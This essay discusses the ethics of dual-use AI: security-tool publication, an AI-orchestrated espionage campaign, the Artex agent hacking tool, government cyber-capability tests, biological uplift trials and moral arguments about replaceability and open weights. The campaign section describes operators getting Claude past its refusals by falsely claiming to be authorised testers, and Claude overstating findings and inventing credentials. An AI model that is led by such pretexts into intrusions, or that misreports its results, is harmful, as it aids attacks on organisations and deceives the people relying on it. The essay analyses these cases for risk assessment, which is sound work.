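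Permission alone isn't always enough to judge an act. A researcher who looks for flaws in a web browser on her own laptop breaks into nobody's system, but a flaw she finds could let a thief into millions of other people's. Her conduct has to be judged by what she does with the flaw. The British act holds suppliers responsible as well as users, by making it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking.

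### Publishing tools and flaws

Arguments about publishing security flaws are older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two famous English locks in London, and some people thought it wrong to discuss such weaknesses openly. A treatise on locks, published two years later with his help, argued that rogues are "very keen in their profession" and already knew more than honest people could teach them. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema gave away a program that checked networks for known weaknesses, and critics compared its release to handing out guns.

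The best argument for openness is that owners can't protect themselves against flaws they don't know about. The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued that software companies used to ignore flaws that researchers reported privately, and fixed them only when publicity made delay embarrassing. Free tools also help small organisations that can't afford a penetration tester.

The best argument against publishing attack code is that it saves criminals work, while many computer owners are slow to install the fix. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers who published working attack code for helping the people who wrote that year's computer worms. Both sides can cite the Slammer worm of January 2003, which infected some 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, and disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre. Its author seems to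 have borrowed from code that the researcher David Litchfield had published, and Litchfield afterwards doubted whether he should publish such code again. But Microsoft had released a fix six months before the worm appeared, and the victims hadn't installed it.

Toolmakers' efforts to prevent misuse also often fail. The company that makes Cobalt Strike, a commercial security testing program, vets its customers, but criminals used pirated copies so widely that in 2023 the company and Microsoft went to court to disrupt their use.

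As a compromise, many researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after a deadline, normally 90 days for Google's researchers. Whether such a deadline is reasonable depends on how long the maker needs to write a fix, how long owners take to install it, and how quickly criminals can exploit the flaw once it is published. AI may have changed that speed more than it has changed the other two factors.

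### The campaign against 30 organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

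Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours trying to get into a system, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and telling it to go ahead.

Claude's training was supposed to make it refuse such work, so the operators falsely said they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing a client's defences with permission. Most of the other software they used was ordinary, freely available testing tools. Anthropic eventually noticed how sustained the activity was, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

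Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned the 80 to 90% figure and wanted to see logs. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, experts, including some at Anthropic, said that effective attacks of this kind still needed skilled people. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated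 out of existence.

LeCun's charge is about Anthropic's motive, and a company can have a commercial motive for publishing something true. Tentler's complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic's report contains no logs that would let anyone else calculate the share of the work Claude did. Even that share would be hard to interpret, because Claude could have done most of the work in a campaign that still needed experts. A head surgeon may handle the scalpel for only 20 minutes of a four-hour operation and still be essential to it.

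*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that critics also pointed to the low success rate. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the system was unstoppable, but the rate matters less when attempts take little effort. To use invented numbers, suppose a team working by hand can attack four organisations and gets into half of them, while the same team with agents attacks 30 and gets into 15%. Using agents lowers the team's success rate but raises the number of victims from two to four or five.

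### Artex

On 26 July 2026 an account called Autumn-27 published Artex, a free testing tool that directs a group of AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect one from another company. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. They took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. An attack on the backup service of ConnectWise, a software company, led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

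In December, American officials said that hackers linked to China had probably used Artex to breach systems at the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, and one that the CIA used (Constantin, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, 2026). It was not clear how serious the breaches were. The system the CIA used was an unclassified one for analysing public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Beijing generally denies such accusations (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

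The developer, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, said he had built Artex for learning, research and authorised testing. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes his statement that malicious use was "entirely counter to my original intent". He took the program down in October, but other people kept distributing copies. One copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a hidden back door that let outsiders control the computer it ran on, so some people who meant to attack others had presumably exposed their own computers.

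### Skill, targets and time

According to the FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. This matters far more for a petty criminal who previously couldn't have broken into a bank's computers than for a national spy agency, which already employs skilled hackers and mainly gains speed.

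Anthropic's example gives a rough idea of how many targets one person could handle. If each job takes the agents one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes, one operator could in principle supervise from 6 jobs at a time (60 ÷ 10) to 120 (240 ÷ 2). The lower figure is more believable, since somebody had to check for Claude's mistakes. It also fits better with Anthropic's estimate that people did 10 to 20% of the work, which implies that one person could do the work of five to ten. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) cites Amazon's finding that small groups now run simultaneous campaigns on a scale they couldn't manage before.

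Defenders have less time to react when intruders use Artex. Some intruders went from choosing a target to having privileged access (control over parts of a system that ordinary users can't touch) in under three hours. Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, but it often moves too fast for defenders to keep up. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes hacking tools, told a reporter that attackers who move this fast are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. So a patient spy might still prefer to work slowly.

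The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures what models can do under controlled conditions. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of security tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A few months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. If a length doubles every *d* months, in a year it grows by a factor of

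2<sup>12/*d*</sup>

which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. They did so well on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended one that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December, two OpenAI models had done the same with a much better protected network in every run they completed. AISI hadn't deliberately planted a way into that network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time it tried. Thesis9's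 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

AISI tested these models with their security safeguards switched off, so the public versions may be much less useful to a thief. Thesis9 also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Real companies often have better alarms and worse software than a simulation, so it is hard to say how the result would apply to them. But because nobody helped the model in these runs, the result answers the doubt about skilled people better than Anthropic's report could.

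### What defenders have gained

Defenders use the same abilities. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 security issues in its own products with the help of AI, far more than it normally finds in a month, according to National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, the shared code that programmers use to build other software. Automated tests had already run on those libraries for millions of hours of computer time.

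A newly found software flaw helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker can use it the same day, while a defender has to write a fix and then persuade everyone to install it. If 10,000 organisations run the software and 90% of them install the fix within a month, the attacker still has 1,000 exposed targets and needs to break into only one of them.

Machine-checked proofs are more promising for defenders because they can rule out a whole class of flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude fixed bugs before proving that the code was secure. This work used to be extremely slow, and verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. An attacker who reads one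 of the new proofs learns mainly where not to look for flaws. The proof is therefore hardly dual use, but the model that wrote it is, because it can also search for flaws.

Each proof covers only the property it states. One of them shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't prevent other kinds of breach, such as an employee giving away a password. The 123 libraries are also a small part of the world's software. The proofs will help defenders more over the coming years than they do this winter.

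### Who may use the best models

In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued for continuing to release models that can help with attacks like this one because the same abilities make them crucial for defence. That is a good reason to give defenders these models, but it doesn't show that everyone else should have them.

Developers have since begun to choose who gets their most capable models for security work. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a scheme in which people who verify their identity get more help with such work. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software. The aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models.

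This head start is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in summer 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The downloadable models can also be much cheaper. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Theft could shorten the head start further. AsiaOne reports that, according to security reviews, state-backed hackers might still be able to get at Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic replied that the reviewers hadn't had access to its systems.

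Restricting access to a model supports part of the tool-neutrality argument, because it treats the same model as safe with one customer and dangerous with another. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the user is responsible. A developer that decides who can be trusted with a model is partly responsible for that decision, like a shopkeeper who chooses to sell someone a knife.

Checking who users are is also a poor substitute for checking permission. An employee of a respected bank may be allowed to test the bank's network but not to read his former wife's e-mail. A developer could ask customers to prove that they control the system they want to test. That would work for a company testing its own network, but not for a researcher who studies a browser on her laptop. In her case, the developer can only consider her record and whether she is likely to report what she finds.

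A list of approved users also tends to favour large organisations. A small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library, may need help more than a bank does and find it harder to get. This long-standing argument for openness is still strong for tools that do more to repair software than to break into it. It is weaker for a program like Artex, which can carry out most of a break-in for anyone who downloads it.

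### Blame for an automated break-in

Suppose ten skilled people spend a month breaking into a hospital's computers and steal 2,000 patients' records, while one person uses AI agents to steal 2,000 similar records from another hospital in an afternoon. Both groups of patients have lost the same thing and have the same complaint, so the automated theft is no worse. Needing the agents doesn't excuse the thief either, since people don't condemn burglary for the skill it takes.

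Automation can make an attacker's conduct worse in two ways. If he leaves AI agents unattended in a hospital's network and they shut down equipment he never meant to touch, he is to blame for taking that risk, though a careless human team could cause the same damage. If he uses the time he saves to steal from 29 more hospitals, he is responsible for all 30 thefts.

Automation changes much more for toolmakers. Anthropic ran the model that the spies used in 2025 and received their instructions, as xAI did with Grok. But the spies claimed to have permission, whereas the reporters who tested Grok admitted that the people in the photographs hadn't consented. A company deserves less blame for helping someone who has deceived it, but this lie was highly predictable. A locksmith who opens a door for a man who falsely says he lives there may have been unlucky, but he is careless if he keeps opening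 doors without asking for evidence. After September 2025, no developer could reasonably accept a user's claim to be a tester without other evidence.

The Artex developer never saw what his users asked for. He may have been entirely honest about his intent, and security researchers had published testing tools for decades without being expected to check every user. But older tools left much of the work and judgment to the person using them. The skill they required kept many people from misusing them, much as the cost of following a car once protected most people's privacy, and Artex removed much of that protection. The developer should have considered this before 26 July, because by October it was too late to withdraw the program. Other people had published similar programs, so he may have made less difference than the FBI's alert suggests, but he had reason to limit the release to testers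 he could identify.

Automation also changes what organisations owe the people whose data they hold. Artex mostly exploits known flaws that the owners haven't fixed. When attackers needed weeks to exploit a published flaw, a hospital that installed updates once a month acted reasonably. If they need only a few hours, the same hospital is taking a risk with its patients' records. The patients then have a complaint against the hospital too, though the thief is no less guilty.

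## Biological misuse and the claim that the information is already available

The developer of Artex could fairly say that hackers already had similar programs. People make a bolder version of this claim about biology, that a chatbot can't make a biological attack more likely because anything dangerous it could explain is already in a library or online. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) argued partly in this way in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They had obtained some worrying answers from chatbots, but these generally matched information "readily available on the internet", which they took as a sign that chatbots did not substantially increase the risk.

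The claim that the information is already available has some support. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that people in an experiment found dangerous material online more easily than the researchers had expected. But people who can find information can't always use it. Mouton and colleagues mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological attack failed because its members didn't understand the bacterium they were using. Unlike a book, a chatbot may be able to help someone work out why an attempt failed. The important question is therefore whether a chatbot helps people do more than they could with the internet alone.

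### A small rise in the odds

Uplift can be expressed as the difference between two probabilities. Let *p*₀ be the chance that someone who tries to cause harm succeeds with what is already available, and *p*₁ the chance with the model as well. The uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If *N* people try, and each success does harm *H*, then

expected added harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

Suppose that 100 people a year try to start an epidemic that would kill a million people. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model and a 2 in 100,000 chance with it. (All these numbers are invented.) The model adds

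100 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

expected deaths a year. In almost every year nobody would succeed and the model would look harmless. By comparison, suppose a guide to picking locks raises the success rate of 100 burglars from 30% to 50%, and each successful burglar takes £1,000. The uplift is 20,000 times larger, but the added harm is only £20,000.

This calculation assumes that the same people try with or without the model. If easier access leads another 50 people to try, expected deaths rise from 1,000 a year to 150 × 0.00002 × 1,000,000 = 3,000. The model then adds 2,000 expected deaths, half of them because more people try. An experiment that assigns volunteers to a task can't measure this effect, since the researchers decide how many people try. A model could also increase *H* by helping someone invent a worse weapon. OpenAI distinguishes this from wider access to known threats and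 tested only the latter.

A sceptic may object that anyone can get a frightening answer by multiplying a guess by a million. The objection is fair to a point. If the chance of success rose from one in a billion to two in a billion, the model would add a tenth of a death a year. So the formula doesn't show that chatbots are dangerous, but it does show that a rise can be tiny and still matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the example of a nuclear engineer. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but an engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million. The engineer also runs the risk again every day, with every component that could fail. (The formula covers only harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to count the people it might save, for instance by speeding up work on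 vaccines.)

### Two studies from 2024

The first published experiments compared written plans and answers. Mouton and colleagues had 15 teams of three play attackers in one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether its biology was sound and whether the attackers could carry it out.

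The researchers combined each plan's scores for biology and logistics by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for logistics would get √(9 × 1) = 3, where an ordinary average would give it 5. This makes sense because an attack fails if either part fails. They found no statistically significant difference in scores between teams with and without a chatbot, and no team produced a workable plan.

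OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. In sessions of up to five hours, people with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

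Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered neither result conclusive. Part way through the RAND study, the researchers noticed that some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team that was very experienced with language models. That team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding ordinary teams. One team is weak evidence, but its score suggests the results depended heavily on who was using the chatbot. With only four teams in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad team could also have hidden a real effect.

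The dispute about OpenAI's result was over a statistical correction. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some large differences by luck, so they often demand stronger evidence for each one. According to Walsh, OpenAI's result would have been significant without this correction. The correction makes sense in a drug trial, where it reduces the risk of concluding that a useless drug works. In a safety test it reduces the risk of a false alarm, which is much less harmful than false reassurance when the danger is a biological weapon. OpenAI itself warned against relying on significance alone.

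### Novices with a chatbot

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. One reason was a set of trials in which the company tested how much its models helped novices plan to acquire biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the uplift in these trials as notable, but point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model needed the safeguards, but didn't claim to have shown that they were necessary.

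Zhang and colleagues ran a larger, computer-based test with 57 novices and eight sets of difficult biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds to work with or without language models, and the other ten alternated between the two. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone, and the true figure was probably between 2.6 and 6.9.

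On three of the four problem sets with scores from experts, novices using models beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best answers. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty with the models' safeguards.

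None of this involved laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has worked with OpenAI on such tests, pointed out that earlier experiments had concentrated on written tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks chosen to resemble parts of a dangerous project. They had 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and the others had only the internet.

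Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The people who used the models most did no better than the rest on the one task where the researchers could make that comparison. Over the eight weeks, the group with access came to have a lower opinion of the models.

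The two results from 2026 may both be right. If an attack requires both a good plan and the skill to carry it out, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of having each. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of making a good plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 0.05%. A chatbot that makes a good plan four times as likely raises this to 0.2%. But if the novice can't do the laboratory work at all, the chance of success stays at zero however good the plan is. Help with written problems is therefore most dangerous when given to someone who has the practical skill but lacks the knowledge.

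### What a null result rules out

A null result, in which researchers find no significant difference, doesn't show that there is none. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without models and 40% of people with them to complete the core tasks. So few succeeded in either group that the trial was much less sensitive than planned, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

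The researchers therefore looked for smaller signs of progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Pooling the results from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62.

In the invented epidemic, the 100 attackers cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without a model. A ratio of 0.74 would mean 260 fewer deaths, 1.42 would mean 420 more, and 2.62 would mean 1,620 more. The trial leaves all three possibilities open, so reporting only that the models made no significant difference does not distinguish between them. The trial does make a tenfold improvement for people like these very unlikely, and some public discussion had assumed effects of that size.

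The volunteers may not resemble attackers, though. They couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, while a determined group could work for years and recruit a biologist, so the trial may underestimate the danger. But they also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, so it may overestimate the danger instead. An average can also hide a few people who benefit enormously, and a biological attack might need only one of them.

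The findings also go out of date quickly. DailyAI reported Mouton as saying that although 2023's chatbots didn't fill the gaps in attackers' knowledge, this didn't mean later ones would also fail to. The laboratory trial's results came out six months after it ended, and by December 2026 most of the models in it were well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do. A finding that a model helped lasts longer in one respect, because a more capable model with the same safeguards would probably help at least as much.

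Developers therefore have to choose safeguards before anyone can prove they are necessary. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it isn't acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding. That is reasonable when the harm could be so large, but it doesn't justify every safeguard. A filter that refuses to explain first-year biology makes it harder for students to learn and prevents almost no misuse.

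### The scientist who takes the job

Even if a model does provide uplift, its developer can reply that another company will soon release one just as good. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). His first example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, "If I don't do it, someone else will."

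Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since somebody else will always take the job. Most people wouldn't accept the excuse from them, but it is hard to refute if you think, as Glover does, that consequences decide whether an act is right. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, bluntly states his position that an action isn't wrong if it would really make no difference. Most of the paper is about how rarely that condition holds.

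Sometimes people mistake a small difference for none. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave with clear consciences. But they have eaten as many beans as before, and the villagers are as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch across the village.

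The scientist's case is different because his refusal wouldn't stop the research. Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because he can describe his act as taking a weapons job that an equally good candidate would otherwise take. If everyone did only that, there would be no more weapons than there are now.

Glover finds a better answer in the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do something useful instead, which the runner-up might never have thought of. Refusing on principle can also make the work less respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. Side effects can also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. AI companies could start a similar spiral if each release without safeguards makes the next company less willing to pay for them.

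Glover admits that these effects don't always justify refusing the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking it. Many people would still want him to refuse, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover suspects that this principle gives too much weight to avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing. He thinks it attracts us partly because we admire people who live by it, and we can admire them while believing that they sometimes choose wrongly.

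### Parfit's two gunmen

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither man made any difference. If an act could be wrong only because of its own effects, neither man would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

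Parfit then had to say who belongs to the set. If both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, Parfit would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. So Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in this case is the two gunmen.

In Parfit's rescue example, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. A fifth person who joins them adds nothing and should save somebody else instead. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) reports Ben Eggleston's objection that Parfit couldn't consistently dismiss unneeded help like this and also treat merely taking part in a harm as wrong. Petersson replies that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set even if merely taking part has no moral weight.

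Parfit had already rejected his earlier appeal to sets of acts in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the gunmen acted wrongly together, but that neither acted wrongly individually in what he called the objective sense, which depends on all the facts, including ones the person couldn't know. Blame depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If each meant to kill and didn't know about the other, each deserves as much blame as any murderer. Parfit added that they don't each get half the blame, because there is no fixed amount to divide.

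In the draft, Parfit also considers people who know that others will do the harm anyway. If refusing requires no sacrifice and there is even a slight chance that enough others will refuse too, he thinks each person should refuse, because refusing can't make things worse and might make them better. If refusing does require a sacrifice, each person has a reason to wait until the others agree to refuse.

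Suppose that three companies each sell a model that could help an attacker, and each says that safeguards are pointless because the other two have none. Each is right, but only because the others act on the same excuse. On Parfit's later view, all three should adopt safeguards if doing so had no drawbacks. But strict filters annoy honest biologists, who may move to a competitor. That risk is a good argument for a law that binds all three companies, so it gives a company little reason to lobby against one.

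Neither of Parfit's accounts quite fits Glover's scientist, however. Both gunmen fired, but the runner-up for the weapons job never worked on weapons, so the scientist's work doesn't belong to a set of harmful acts. Someone else's willingness to do the work doesn't change who did it. If a hired killer shoots a man, the man's widow has a complaint against the killer even if others were willing to take the contract.

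### Whom replaceability excuses

Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack isn't excused because he could have learned the same things from a library. He would have been just as guilty if he had used the library. He also isn't excused if another member of his group would have asked the questions in his place.

The claim that the information is already available can excuse a toolmaker in ordinary cases. If a student asks a chatbot a question that any textbook answers, the answer would barely help a would-be attacker and the student learns something, so the developer has no good reason to refuse. The same reasoning supports publishing many of the tools that security testers use.

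If another user asks the same question after writing that he wants to poison his neighbours, the uplift is just as small, because he could still find the answer in the textbook. But a company that knowingly lets its model answer him has taken part in what he is doing. A shopkeeper who sold a knife to a man who had threatened his own wife couldn't excuse himself by pointing to another knife shop across the road. Since the uplift is the same for both users, it can't be what makes helping the poisoner wrong.

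Refusing a would-be poisoner may also do more good than the library comparison suggests. People who lose one means of doing harm don't always find another, as the figures for coal gas in England and Wales showed, and some poisoners will give up before they reach the library. If he makes a plain threat, the company also has a chance to warn somebody.

A company that defends releasing a dangerous model by saying "someone else will" has more to prove: that another company would release an equally capable model just as soon, with no better safeguards, and that its own release wouldn't encourage others. A model released a year early adds a year of risk, as DeepNude's programmer unintentionally admitted about his app. Proving all this would show only that the release leaves the world no worse off, and the company would still have to answer for an attack it knowingly helped with.

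### After the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model, and people with some skill can remove its safeguards.

Publishing a model reduces how much risk other developers' safeguards can prevent. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1 in 100,000 with the internet alone, 3 in 100,000 with the best public model, and 5 in 100,000 with a company's private one. Before anyone published the public model, safeguards on the private model could prevent a rise of 4 in 100,000. Afterwards they can prevent a rise of only 2 in 100,000, and none once a public model is as good as the private one. They may still stop people who wouldn't bother to download a public model and remove its safeguards, so publication reduces their value less against those people than against determined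 attackers.

If downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones in biology, as they are in cyber security, a safeguard on a new private model provides protection for about that long, which may be worth having. In the invented example, where a model adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, a six-month delay would prevent about 500 of them. The delay would be worth more if governments and hospitals used the time to prepare.

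The changing baseline also lets developers understate what they have done. Suppose five companies publish models in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. Each company compares its model with the previous one and truthfully reports a very small uplift. Together they have raised the chance from 1 to 6 in 100,000, which in the example means 5,000 more expected deaths a year. Like the bandits who took the beans, each company counts only its own small contribution. A developer should therefore compare a model with what people could do before any such models existed, to measure the companies' combined effect, and with the latest model available, to measure what this release adds.

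The first developer to publish a model can't defend the decision by pointing to other public models, because there are none yet. Later developers can fairly say that they add less to what is already public. If their models are no more capable than those already available, withholding them would protect hardly anyone, and it would hurt researchers who can't afford a private model or need to study one closely. So counterfactual impact may well determine whether to withhold a model or build a filter. But a company that still runs its own model shouldn't help someone who says he wants to start an epidemic, even if he could download an equally good model elsewhere.
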